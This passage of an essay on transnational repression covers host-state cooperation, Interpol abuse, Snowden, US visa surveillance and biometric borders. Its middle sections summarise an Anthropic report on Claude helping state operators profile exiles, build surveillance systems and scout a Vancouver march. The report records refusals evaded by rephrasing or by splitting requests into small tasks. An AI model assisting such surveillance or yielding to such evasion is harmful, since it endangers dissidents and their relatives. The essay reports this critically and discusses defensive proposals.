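The old total plus the 126 new incidents comes to 1,345, so the researchers presumably also found about 30 earlier ones. Some of the growth in the table therefore reflects better records. The yearly figures also do not rise steadily. Freedom House reported 125 incidents for 2023, and its *Mass Incidents Mark Dramatic Year of Transnational Repression* reported 160 for 2024. Freedom House seems to count each person in a group separately, so one flight can change a year's total. If so, the 40 Uyghur men whom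 Thailand sent to China in February 2025 made up most of that year's 48 unlawful deportations.

The database leaves out much of what exiles experience. It does not count what Freedom House calls "threats from a distance", such as spyware and pressure on relatives. It also omits people whose fate the researchers could not establish, including many of the Iranians the United States deported on chartered flights. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Democracies Are Scrambling to Respond as Transnational Repression Worsens* gives a rough guess of ten unreported cases for every one reported. This is an impression from conversations with exiles, and nobody can check it.

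Some successful pressure would not count as an incident. *Transnational Repression* (Pousadela, 2026) describes a human rights conference in Buenos Aires in August 2026. The Chinese ambassador complained that Uyghur activists were going to take part, and the city legislature withdrew the venue a few days before the opening. The organisers held the conference in another room. Nobody attacked the activists, but they learned that a complaint from Beijing could influence a legislature as far away as Argentina.

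### Host governments that cooperate

In 780 of the 1,219 incidents, or 64 per cent, the host country's authorities helped the government pursuing the exile. Detention was the most common tactic, with 503 cases. The Thai government behaved like the dependent kings on Gibbon's Roman frontier when it returned the Uyghurs. The men had spent more than a decade in immigration detention, and other countries had offered to take them. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said that sending them to China had helped avoid "retaliation".

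Mokyr's argument relies on different governments persecuting different views, but this did not protect the Uyghurs who fled to Thailand. Thailand did not object to their religion or politics, yet it sent them back because China could hurt its economy. A host that is merely indifferent to a dissenter's views may protect him only when the government pursuing him is weak.

Governments in East Africa helped one another. Kenyan officers helped Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi in November 2024, and Kenya's foreign minister later defended the operation by citing trade between the two countries. Tanzanian authorities assaulted and deported Kenyan and Ugandan activists who had come to watch an opposition leader's trial. These governments all faced restless activists around election time, so each benefited if it could reach its critics in the others' territory.

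Southeast Asia and East Africa accounted for 69 of the 126 incidents in 2025, against 14 in Europe. These numbers do not measure the risk to each exile, because nobody knows how many exiles live in each region. Yana Gorokhovskaia of Freedom House gives a good reason why so many attacks happen close to home. She says immigration restrictions stop most dissidents from getting far, so Cambodians go to Thailand and Russians to Turkey (Taipei Times, 2026). Exiles who cannot get into a safer country have to settle in one whose government is on good terms with their own.

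Most exiles have to pay for their own security, but in a country willing to protect them, the police can make a great difference to a few. In October 2025, French officers moved the founder of a Russian prisoners' rights group between safe houses until they could arrest the men suspected of plotting to kill him.

### Relatives and wanted notices

In *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (2025), Nate Schenkkan, who used to direct special research at Freedom House, gives four causes for the spread of these practices. The first is impunity. As power has shifted away from the United States and its allies, governments such as those of China, India and Turkey have had less to fear from pursuing people abroad. Schenkkan adds that assassinations and kidnappings by the United States and Israel have weakened the norm against doing so. The other causes are technology, a market that sells surveillance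 more cheaply, and migration. More people now live abroad, where their governments may want to pursue them, while many host states have made migration harder and more dangerous.

Technology has also given governments more reason to care about exiles, because a critic in Berlin can now reach readers at home within seconds. Governments have little reason to pursue an exile whom nobody at home can read, so success at the fifth step, getting work back to readers, makes the fourth more dangerous.

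A government can also punish an exile without sending anyone abroad, by threatening relatives who stayed behind. Schenkkan calls this "coercion-by-proxy", and it is at least as old as the jailing of Pierre Bayle's brother. CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression* cites an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which interviewed 105 Chinese exiles in 23 countries. Half had relatives in China whom the authorities had questioned or intimidated, often within hours of the exile attending a protest. All 105 were already targets of repression, so the share among all Chinese people abroad is surely lower. The speed is more striking, because someone had to identify the protester, find the family and send an officer the same day.

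Governments can also use Interpol to get foreign police to stop an exile. Interpol shares information between the police forces of its 196 member countries but cannot arrest anyone. A member government can ask it to issue a Red Notice, which alerts other forces that a person is wanted, and each country decides how to respond. Interpol's constitution forbids political cases, but under its rules it generally presumes that a member's request is reasonable. Its review team of 45 people checks more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, about one per reviewer every working day, as well as less formal alerts.

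Freedom House linked 11 incidents in 2025 to Interpol. In one, Kenyan police detained the Sudanese politician Yassir Arman at Nairobi airport and released him a day later, after seeing that the Interpol notice was political. Two Salvadoran lawyers, Ivania Cruz and Rudy Joya, faced extradition proceedings in Spain before winning asylum there. Polish border guards stopped the Turkmen activist Aysoltan Niyazova because of a notice that had led to her detention in Croatia three years earlier. None of the host governments handed these people over, so the separation between states still protected them, but only after a request from a hostile government had put them in the hands of the police or the courts.

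The barristers Ben Keith and Rhys Davies, who represent people fighting such notices, consider 11 a serious underestimate. In Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper*, they point to people who are refused visas or have their bank accounts closed and never learn why. They also discuss a BBC investigation based on leaked Interpol files. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Interpol checked Russian requests more closely but still approved about 90 per cent of them. About half of the people who complained about a Russian notice got it removed.

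Keith and Davies call the gap between approvals and later removals the clearest available measure of false positives. The gap shows that the checks miss many bad requests. It does not show that half of all Russian notices are political, because people with a strong case or a good lawyer are more likely to complain, and others never find out that a notice exists.

### The religious-affairs desk

Pursuing exiles takes a lot of office work. Before anyone threatens a relative or requests a notice, someone has to read what exiles publish, often in several languages, work out who knows whom and write reports for superiors. Until 2026 there was little direct evidence of language models doing this work. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report on misuse of its services. The chapter on surveillance has ten case studies, most of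 them about people working for governments or selling to them. All the operators used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than its most powerful ones.

One of these operators ran what was probably an intelligence desk serving China's religious-affairs bureaucracy. The desk compiled files on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Claude translated and summarised material and put it into standard Chinese-language reports. Each report had a section for *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", a term United Front officials, who deal with groups outside the Communist Party, use for anything that could give them leverage over a person. The targets included private citizens, such as a teacher at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

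AI replaced translators, analysts and clerks in this operation. Anthropic writes that the unit once had many teams of analysts and shrank to a single office that produces "thousands of investigations per month". In the case study, Anthropic gives no earlier staff numbers and does not explain how it knows about the teams, so it is uncertain how much labour AI saved. An investigation that fills in a template may also contain little detail. Still, thousands a month is far more than the two files a week that d'Hémery managed.

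Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case, although the operator told Claude to adopt "China's standpoint" and to describe Falun Gong as an evil cult. Translating a cardinal's speech is ordinary work, and it is hard to tell from one such request what the summary is for. Anthropic banned the accounts, which cut off the desk's access to Claude, but the officials presumably kept the files already produced.

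### Police reports and a march in Vancouver

A second set of accounts carried out what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent. Anthropic believes they belonged to a municipal cyber police unit, a police academy student and a local state security bureau. The police unit used Claude to help monitor public opinion and produce daily reports. Among the social media accounts the unit followed was Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher, which publishes protest footage and censored news from China to a large audience.

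The state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents and campaign groups abroad, and to profile particular activists. It also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers this scouting the most serious part of the case. Organisers usually publish such details so that people can come, so Claude probably saved the bureau some searching but told it nothing secret. The danger is that someone could photograph the marchers and identify them with a face search, and local police in China could then visit their families. Anthropic does not report that anyone from the bureau went to Vancouver.

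The march took place in Canada, which officially opposes such interference. That March, researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to civil society, had argued in *Transnational Repression in the Age of Upheaval* (2026) that the government's pursuit of closer ties with autocracies and its uncritical enthusiasm for AI put members of diasporas at risk.

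Claude's refusals were unreliable. It refused to produce a weekly stability maintenance report, but when the user asked again in a different way, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens as candidates for some form of "control", such as a coercive interview or close monitoring of their movements. In another of the three operations, Claude complied throughout many sessions. Anthropic banned the accounts and says it is using the failures to improve its safeguards and training. By then the bureau had written a manual of its method, including the instruction telling Claude to play an intelligence analyst, and its staff could try the same instructions on another model.

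AI sometimes saved little labour. A contractor who probably worked for Chinese government clients had Claude process 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day and turn them into briefings for officials. One person could read that many articles in a day. The contractor gained more from having Claude score each article for political sensitivity and rewrite its contents in official language.

In another case, the operator needed either AI or a skilled translator. Someone in China who spoke no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants among people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived and advised on whether the approach was convincing. The operator also looked for people under financial stress or with family still in Xinjiang. The fighters served in units that China classes as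 terrorist, so they are not dissenters in the usual sense. But the same operator planned to discredit journalists at the *Uyghur Post* and to have many accounts report them to social media companies. Claude refused requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas, but helped with most of the rest.

### Iran's case files

In Iran, the operators used Claude mainly to write software. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units, which it ties with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit, which had seven departments and offices across the provinces, claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, or about 25 every working day. Anthropic does not attribute all those profiles to Claude. The unit used the model to build screens for a central system of case files and to analyse 155,216 Twitter posts, from which it picked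 out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts, few enough for a small team to read in full.

The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude for its engineering work, which included building tools to identify the people behind phone numbers and anonymous accounts. Other officers used these tools to build profiles. Each person's file in the central system had space for their identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab marked "action". Anthropic does not report what the action was in any particular case.

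Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with many of their software requests. In a separate Iranian case, it refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the user divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Software can seem innocent until someone connects it to the rest of a surveillance system. Banning the accounts stopped Claude from building or repairing anything more for the units, but some of the tools were already in use.

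Iranian exiles have used the same technology. In another chapter, Anthropic links a group of accounts to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled opposition organisation. The people behind the accounts used Claude to sort people inside Iran by city, occupation, politics and arrest history, and to impersonate a real activist in conversations with his contacts. They wanted to spread the organisation's message in Iran. If the Iranian security services obtained those files, they would have a list of suspects.

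### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

The Mali case shows most clearly how much specialist labour a model can replace. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covers all three of Mali's mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can produce a file on any phone number. At the subscriber's request, the software could write these files without a warrant, although Malian law requires a court order for some of the records.

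A project of this size would normally need a team of engineers or a foreign supplier. Anthropic says Claude was the "primary engineering workforce" and does not mention any refusals. The finished system used other models, which ran on the service's own machines, to read the calls and write the files on real people. When Anthropic banned the consultant, he lost Claude's help with further design, but the system continued to work.

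Banning an account is therefore most effective where Claude does the daily work, as at the religious-affairs desk, and least where Claude has already built something that can run without it. Even a desk that needs a model every day can look for a replacement. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said some users had moved to open models when the company's safeguards caused them too much trouble.

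Mali's system for monitoring people at home also affects those who have left. An exile in Paris who phones his mother in Bamako would leave a record on her side of the call. If the service wanted to put pressure on him, it could use such records to find the relatives and friends he still speaks to.

Governments without their own consultant may be able to buy a finished product on the market that Schenkkan describes. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was being used to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. It linked the account to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company. The platform sorted Iranians abroad into supporters and opponents of the government. The developer had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts, but Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage.

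### Cheaper surveillance of the same people

The evidence about what happened to the people under surveillance is much thinner than the evidence about the software.

| Operation | Who ran it, according to Anthropic (confidence) | Reported effect on the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Religious-affairs files | Accounts linked to a Chinese intelligence operation (not stated) | None |
| Stability maintenance | Municipal police and state security (not stated) | Ten people named for "control", with no word on whether police acted |
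| Press briefings | A contractor for Chinese government clients (medium) | None |
| Recruitment in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security (low) | Operator contacted people and offered money, result unknown |
| Iranian case files | Units tied to security agencies (high) | Officers used the tools to profile Iranians |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | Probably an independent consultant for the intelligence service (not stated) | System in use, no named victims |
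| Commercial profiling | S2T or someone acting for it (not stated) | No sign that S2T's later stages reached real targets |

In the Syrian case, Anthropic has low confidence about whether the operator was a contractor or a state employee. It is more confident that the work served the Chinese government, because the targets and reports matched that government's priorities.

No case study follows a named exile from Claude's report to an arrest, an assault or a threat. Anthropic could see what users typed into its service but little of what officers did afterwards. It also sees only the customers it catches. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Iran, so operators there had to evade its restrictions, and a security office that used a Chinese model instead would never appear in its records. NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* reports that OpenAI has described a comparable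 case, so the practice is not limited to Claude, but neither company can say how common it is.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that it catches abuse. But its admissions that Claude first refused a request and then complied when it was rephrased, and that the Malian system is still running, are more believable because they don't help its reputation.

Klein told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases support him about groups, since Tibetans, Uyghurs, Falun Gong members and Iranian opposition figures were targets long before language models existed. But lower costs may well change which individuals in those groups attract attention. An office with ten analysts has to concentrate on leaders, but with a language model it can also open a file on a college teacher.

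Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression* makes the stronger claim that AI systems have become "a core engine" of this repression. Freedom House's figures neither confirm nor refute this. They show almost the same number of physical incidents in 2025 as in 2023, and the most common methods, detention and deportation, depend far more on the host government's cooperation than on software. But the figures leave out spying and pressure on relatives, where cheap monitoring would help the pursuing government most.

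A government that wants to kidnap an exile in Toronto needs agents there and risks a quarrel with Canada, but it can frighten his parents using a police officer it already employs in their town. The hard part used to be learning what each of thousands of emigrants was saying and doing, as the Stasi found when it tried to read everyone's letters. Language models make this easier. They could therefore make exiles less safe without any increase in kidnappings, and even a host government that guards its borders and refuses every extradition request could do little about it.

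### What Citizen Lab's researchers propose

In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026), Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen responded to Anthropic's findings in October. The website anoni.net summarises their argument in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). They value the detail in the Anthropic cases because earlier warnings had mostly reasoned from what AI could do, but they acknowledge that nothing in those cases proves that the online scouting led to physical attacks. They want AI companies to treat transnational repression as a separate category from domestic surveillance and influence campaigns.

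Pundyk and colleagues first ask companies to report such cases in a standard form and to warn the people affected. Google and Apple already notify users whom state-backed hackers have attacked. Warning people is harder for an AI company, because the exile described in a file written by Claude may never have used Claude. The researchers therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages they read. If a Tibetan association learned that an intelligence desk was profiling its members, it could take more care with public lists and photographs. However, a general warning might frighten people who were never targets. In earlier interviews, the researchers found that digital threats led exiles to censor themselves and withdraw from campaigning.

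They also want companies to look for combinations of tasks, since a search for obvious words such as "dissident" is easy to evade. Requests to monitor social media, locate people, guess their politics or list their weaknesses are each fairly common, but together they suggest a security office. Looking for such combinations could have exposed the religious-affairs desk sooner. It would work less well against someone who spread the tasks over several accounts, and it doesn't help once the work has moved to a local model.

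The third proposal is to preserve detailed records of each case, including evidence of who was responsible. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese edition of the summary, sets this out more fully. Victims have already brought lawsuits, and police have opened criminal investigations, where digital surveillance led to physical harm. A company's logs could supply the link between a file and an attack that is missing from all of Anthropic's cases. The researchers accept that the law on what companies may keep differs between countries and is still disputed.

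Records alone would not bring many officials to court. In Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026), Anstis and Michaelsen explain that foreign officials often have immunity, that courts have limited power over acts committed abroad, and that governments weigh such cases against their other interests. By 8 November, anoni.net had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI to the proposals.

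## Edward Snowden in Russia and foreign critics in the United States

An exile needs a state that will let him in. This is the third of the five steps, and the one where rivalry between states should help most. In 2013 the American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden found refuge in Russia, a rival of the United States, despite the US government's enormous surveillance capacity. The United States has also long been a refuge for critics of other governments, but since 2025 its officials have searched visa records, social media and a private list of names for foreigners whose political activity they object to.

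### From Hong Kong to Moscow

Snowden worked in Hawaii for a contractor to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications around the world. He copied thousands of secret documents about its programmes, told his employer that he needed medical leave, and flew to Hong Kong on 20 May 2013. Nobody stopped him because nobody yet suspected him. Newspapers published the first articles based on the documents on 5 June, and four days later he revealed that he was the source.

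The United States now knew who Snowden was and roughly where he was. Prosecutors charged him with theft and with offences under the Espionage Act, the State Department cancelled his passport, and Washington asked Hong Kong to arrest him. Hong Kong had an extradition agreement with the United States, but it is part of China. The Hong Kong government replied that the request was incomplete and that it had no legal grounds to hold him. On 23 June he flew to Moscow, intending to continue through Cuba to Ecuador. He could not travel further without a valid passport, so the United States had helped to strand him in a country that was unlikely to return him. He spent 39 days in the transit zone of Sheremetyevo airport.

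Smaller states were more open to pressure. Snowden applied for asylum in about twenty countries, and several European governments said he could apply only from their soil, which he could not reach. Vice-President Joe Biden telephoned Ecuador's president and asked him to refuse. On 2 July the Bolivian president, Evo Morales, was flying home from a conference in Moscow when France and Portugal withdrew permission for his flight because of a false rumour that Snowden was on board. Bolivia said Spain and Italy had done the same. Morales landed in Vienna and waited for about 13 hours. Within days Bolivia, Venezuela and Nicaragua offered Snowden asylum, but he had no safe way to get to any of them.

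Russia gave Snowden a year's asylum on 1 August 2013, permanent residence in 2020 and citizenship in September 2022. The NSA could collect calls and emails, but this did not enable the United States to get him back. Unlike Gibbon's Roman fugitive, Snowden left before anyone was looking for him, so a border list like Russia's would not have stopped him. Software that detected his unusual copying of files might have stopped him if it had sent an alert before he left on 20 May.

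### What Russia gained

Vladimir Putin at first said that Snowden could stay only if he stopped harming "our American partners". Russia admitted him anyway and faced few consequences. President Barack Obama called off a meeting with Putin, but Russia could present itself as the protector of a man who had exposed American spying. In April 2014 Snowden appeared by video on Putin's annual phone-in programme and asked whether Russia also collected millions of people's communications. Putin denied that it did so on a mass scale. Snowden later wrote that he had wanted to get the denial on record, and in 2016 he publicly criticised a new Russian surveillance law.

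Russia was jailing its own critics when it took Snowden in, so it was not acting on a principle of protecting dissent. Mokyr described rulers who sheltered a dissenter to spite a rival, and such refuge lasts only as long as the quarrel continues or the exile remains useful. Russian citizenship has made Snowden's position somewhat more secure, since the country's constitution forbids handing its citizens over to other states.

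Few exiles have as much to offer a great power as Snowden did. The Uyghurs whom Thailand returned to China, for example, had no such value to a rival government. Snowden also hardly needed Russia to reach readers at home, because he had given his documents to journalists who published them in Britain and the United States. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

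### How American officials chose students

Many critics of foreign governments live in the United States on student or work visas and have never applied for asylum. They can stay only as long as the US government lets them. Officials had access to visa applicants' opinions well before the recent campaign. In 2019 the State Department began requiring nearly all applicants to list every social media username they had used in the previous five years, according to the Knight Institute's page on *Doc Society v. Rubio*, a lawsuit against the rule.

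The best evidence on what changed in 2025 comes from a trial in Boston that July, after the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued over the arrest of pro-Palestinian students and academics. In *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, the judge, Young (2025), describes a cable titled "Catch and Revoke" that Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent to more than 200 diplomatic posts on 28 February 2025. Rubio told consular officers to monitor visa holders, including those already in the United States, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone who misused it. According to a later cable, visa revocations for all reasons between 1 March and 15 April were 150 per cent higher than in the same weeks of 2024.

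Peter Hatch, who ran an intelligence office in the Department of Homeland Security, testified about how his staff investigated protesters. His superiors sent him to a website he had not known of before March 2025. It was run by Canary Mission, a private group that names people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel or Jews, and it listed more than 5,000 people. Hatch estimated that a small group of analysts would need six months to review the names, so he moved staff from counter-terrorism, cyber and trade work into a "Tiger Team". The team wrote reports on fewer than 250 people, less than 5 per cent of those it looked up.

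Officials could decide individual cases within days. On 6 March 2025 analysts issued reports on Mahmoud Khalil, who had helped lead protests at Columbia University, and Yunseo Chung, a student. Both were permanent residents. On 8 March John Armstrong, the senior consular official, recommended that Rubio declare them deportable, and Rubio did so the same day. Officers arrested Khalil that evening. Armstrong had relied only on the analysts' reports and a covering letter for each person. The letters mentioned Hamas flyers at a protest but gave no evidence that Khalil or Chung had handed them out. Armstrong warned Rubio that Homeland Security had found no other ground for deporting them. The law Rubio used allows the deportation of foreigners whose presence could seriously harm American foreign policy. The government could point to only four earlier uses, all in the 1990s and none about speech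 inside the country.

Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student, co-wrote an article in a student newspaper that criticised her university's response to the war in Gaza. The Knight Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech* lists a letter referring her case to the State Department, a recommendation to revoke her visa and a notice that the department had done so, all dated 21 March 2025. Officers arrested her four days later, before anyone had told her that she had lost the visa.

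According to Hatch, people did this work and were limited mainly by their time. A language model would largely remove that limit, since looking into all 5,000 people would cost $5,000 to $20,000 at the price Lermen and colleagues paid. But a model that started from the same website would also start from the website's accusations, which the Knight Institute says Homeland Security's reports repeated without checking.

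Officials did use software to search a whole population in a separate operation that spring. They ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI database of criminal records and got roughly 6,400 matches. The government then cancelled thousands of students' registrations, including those of people with trivial charges or dismissed cases. It restored many of them after losing repeatedly in court. The search covered police records, not opinions, and required only an ordinary database query.

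### What unions allege about AI

On 6 March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search student visa holders' accounts for signs of sympathy with Hamas. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students* summarises the plan, which also included checking news reports and lawsuits for students whom police had arrested at protests. Both sources are good evidence of officials' intentions but do not establish what system they built.

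Three trade unions make a much broader claim in a lawsuit that began that October. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, helps represent them. In EFF's *Supplemental Amended Complaint* (2026), they allege that the government uses AI to monitor what every visa holder in the country says online. They list the views they think it looks for, such as criticism of Israel, American culture or the Trump administration. They base parts of the list on officials' statements. For example, Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, wrote that officials were working continuously to revoke or deny the visas of foreigners "who espouse hatred for America or its people".

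In *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, the government's lawyers, Clayton and Jude (2026), describe the supposed programme as "an assortment of statements and actions" by several agencies. They say that a March 2025 cable on vetting lets a consular officer treat a social media post as a reason to ask more questions, but forbids revoking a visa on suspicion alone. They also repeat the complaint's figure that the agency handling work permits, asylum and naturalisation reported 12,502 individual social media checks in the year to September 2025.

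That is about 50 each working day. The complaint cites an Associated Press report that the administration was reviewing all 55 million foreigners with US visas. The two figures don't conflict, because they cover different groups. No government could keep 55 million people under review by hand, so some automation is very likely. But that could be software that compares visa records with arrest records, and the claim that a model is judging people's opinions remains an allegation.

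People have changed their behaviour without knowing the answer. EFF reports that union members said in a survey that they had altered what they posted, most often about the Trump administration, and some had stopped going to rallies. One decided not to report a wage theft claim. The unions ran the survey and are suing, so it is weak evidence of how common this is. At the Boston trial, Nadje Al-Ali, a professor at Brown University and a permanent resident, testified that she had cancelled trips abroad and given up an article about Hamas and Israel. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* argues that self-censorship will be the most serious effect of AI surveillance, though Al-Ali was frightened by news of one arrest.

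### The government's reasons and the rulings against it

Rubio compares a visa to an invitation. In March 2025 he argued that the government would refuse a visa to a student who announced on the application form that he supported Hamas and planned to shut down a university, so it may expel a student who does these things after arriving. "This is not about free speech," he said. President Trump's January 2025 order on antisemitism described harassment and violence against Jewish students. Armstrong told the court that mistakes in vetting could lead to another attack like those of 11 September 2001.

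These reasons would justify expelling someone who had committed violence or given Hamas money. They fit Khalil's case poorly, because the analysts noted no criminal history in their report. Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that foreigners lawfully in the country have the same right to free speech as citizens, and that officials had set out to frighten those foreigners into silence.

Judges in other cities have also ruled against the government. In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), a student newspaper complained that its foreign writers were censoring themselves. Judge Noël Wise held that the laws on deportation and visa revocation are unconstitutional when officials use them against protected speech. She did not order officials to stop using the deportation law because Congress has reserved that power to the Supreme Court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Stanford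 Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio*.

A third case concerns foreigners whom the State Department accuses of helping to censor Americans online. According to Biz Legal Services' *Judge halts visa denials tied to social media work* (2026), consular officers were to search applicants' CVs and public profiles for jobs in fact-checking, content moderation or disinformation research. Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy in *CITR v. Rubio* (2026) because it discriminated by viewpoint. The docket for the unions' case, in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, shows only a preliminary ruling.

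| Case | Latest ruling | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAUP (Boston) | January 2026: judge set the deportation policy aside | Appeal awaiting a hearing date; appeals court has suspended extra protection for the groups' members |
| Stanford Daily (California) | 28 August 2026: both laws unconstitutional as applied to protected speech | Government appealed on 18 October; appeals court agreed to hurry the case |
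| Technology researchers (Washington) | 14 July 2026: judge suspended the visa policy | No final judgment in that ruling |
| Unions (New York) | 1 October 2026: judge refused to dismiss the case | No ruling on whether the AI monitoring exists |

The Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* describes where the Boston appeal stands. Higher courts may still reverse these decisions. For now, the decisions protect foreign critics, provided that judges can overrule the host government and the government obeys them. This protection does not come from rivalry between states or from weak policing.

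### Faces and border towers

Homeland Security has also made it harder to enter or stay in the United States under a false name. A rule in force since December 2025 lets border officers photograph all foreigners when they arrive and leave. Immigration officers inside the country use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face with government photographs. Someone who had once given his real name at an airport could not easily return under a different one.

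*The global net* (Anna, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation of AI surveillance towers on the Mexican border. At least 350 are operating, and the government plans to spend $1 billion on 1,500 more, or about $670,000 each. When a tower's radar detects movement, a camera zooms in, software classifies the source as a person, an animal or a vehicle, and the system alerts the Border Patrol. Neighbouring towers can then follow the person. The border agency says the towers have increased arrests and discouraged people from crossing, though it has an interest in saying so.

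Surveillance towers catch people who are trying to hide, but many asylum seekers used to cross the border and look for an officer, because American law let them apply once they were on US soil. For them, President Trump's proclamation of January 2025, which barred asylum for people crossing the southern border, was a far bigger obstacle than any camera. The government has also tried to deport people to countries other than their own. Law360's *1st Circ. Backs Notice Requirement For 3rd-Country Removals* reports that in September 2026 an appeals court left in place an order requiring the government to first give them notice and a chance to object if they might face persecution there.

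### Europe's Entry/Exit System

The European Union's biometric border system, the Entry/Exit System, tracks visitors' border crossings without examining their opinions. It began on 12 October 2025 and was due to cover every external border of 29 European countries by April 2026. It applies to visitors from outside the EU who come for up to 90 days in any 180. On a first visit, an officer or a machine records the traveller's passport details, a facial photograph and four fingerprints. The system then logs each entry and exit, replacing the passport stamp, and calculates how long the visitor may stay. It normally keeps the record for three years, or five if it has no record of the visitor leaving.

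A dissenter can still arrive as a tourist and then apply for asylum. The system will show when he entered and whether he has overstayed, but neither fact is a reason to refuse him protection. Under the Refugee Convention of 1951, governments should not punish refugees for entering illegally if the refugees come directly from danger and promptly report to the authorities. The drafters knew that people fleeing a government often cannot get valid papers from it.

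The records do prevent a person whom one European country has turned away from trying another under a new name, and they make it easier to find someone who overstays while hoping for a change of policy. EU law also limits when officials may give the data to other governments and prohibits transfers that would endanger refugees. But legislators can change those limits without replacing any equipment, and officials in Zhengzhou used a health system to stop a protest without changing the rules first.

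### Who gets in

The number of people who find refuge has changed greatly in recent years, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. The UN refugee agency counted 42.7 million refugees at the end of 2024, but nobody publishes a separate count of dissenters. Most of the refugees had fled war, and about two-thirds were in countries bordering their own.

European countries received about 399,000 asylum applications in the first half of 2025, 23 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to the EU's asylum agency. Syrians accounted for much of the fall, because the government that many of them had fled collapsed in December 2024. The Entry/Exit System cannot have caused the fall, since no border post used it until October 2025.

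In the United States, the president sets a yearly ceiling on how many refugees the country will bring in from abroad.

| Year to September | Ceiling | Refugees admitted (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 2020 | 18,000 | 11,800 |
| 2024 | 125,000 | 100,000 |
| 2025 | 125,000 | 38,000 |

The pandemic reduced refugee admissions in 2020. Nearly all the 2025 arrivals came before Trump suspended the programme on 20 January, and he first set the next year's ceiling at 7,500. These figures exclude people who apply for asylum from inside the country, but politics affected those applicants too. In November 2025, after an Afghan man shot two National Guard members in Washington, the government paused its immigration agency's asylum decisions. Border technology improved throughout the decade, while refugee admissions fell, rose more than eightfold and fell again.

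Biometric borders therefore have not ended refuge, because a government can still admit anyone it wants to. But dissenters can no longer rely on weak policing to enter without permission and live unnoticed. That option mattered most when the host government was unwilling to admit them, because someone who slipped across the border could wait for a friendlier government and apply then. As checks improve, fewer people will be able to wait inside the country, and a change of president can decide whether they get in at all.

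## A world of two AI powers that can monitor everyone

Most of the exiles in the earlier cases could turn to several governments for refuge. Bernardino Ochino tried at least four, and Edward Snowden applied to about twenty. Some writers on the long-term future worry about a world with far fewer governments. In *Nexus*, excerpted by Zen Book Club, the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes two ways this could happen. Computers make it easier to concentrate information and power, so a few empires, or a single one, might control the world more tightly than the British or Soviet empires did. Small states such as Tonga and Qatar would then become colonial possessions again. Or humanity could split along a "Silicon Curtain" between rival digital empires.

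Suppose two such empires divide the world between them, and each can read messages, recognise faces and identify anonymous writers anywhere in its territory. The states would still be rivals, but their policing would no longer be weak, so this imaginary world tests whether rivalry alone could protect dissenters.

### Caplan on free neighbours

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks what would make a totalitarian government last. By totalitarian he means a government that tries to remake how people think and behave, as Stalin's, Hitler's and Mao's did. Only military defeat removed Hitler. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems were most secure while millions starved. Caplan concludes that succession is the weak point of such governments. Khrushchev, Deng and Gorbachev each relaxed the system they inherited,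 although it could have continued as it was.

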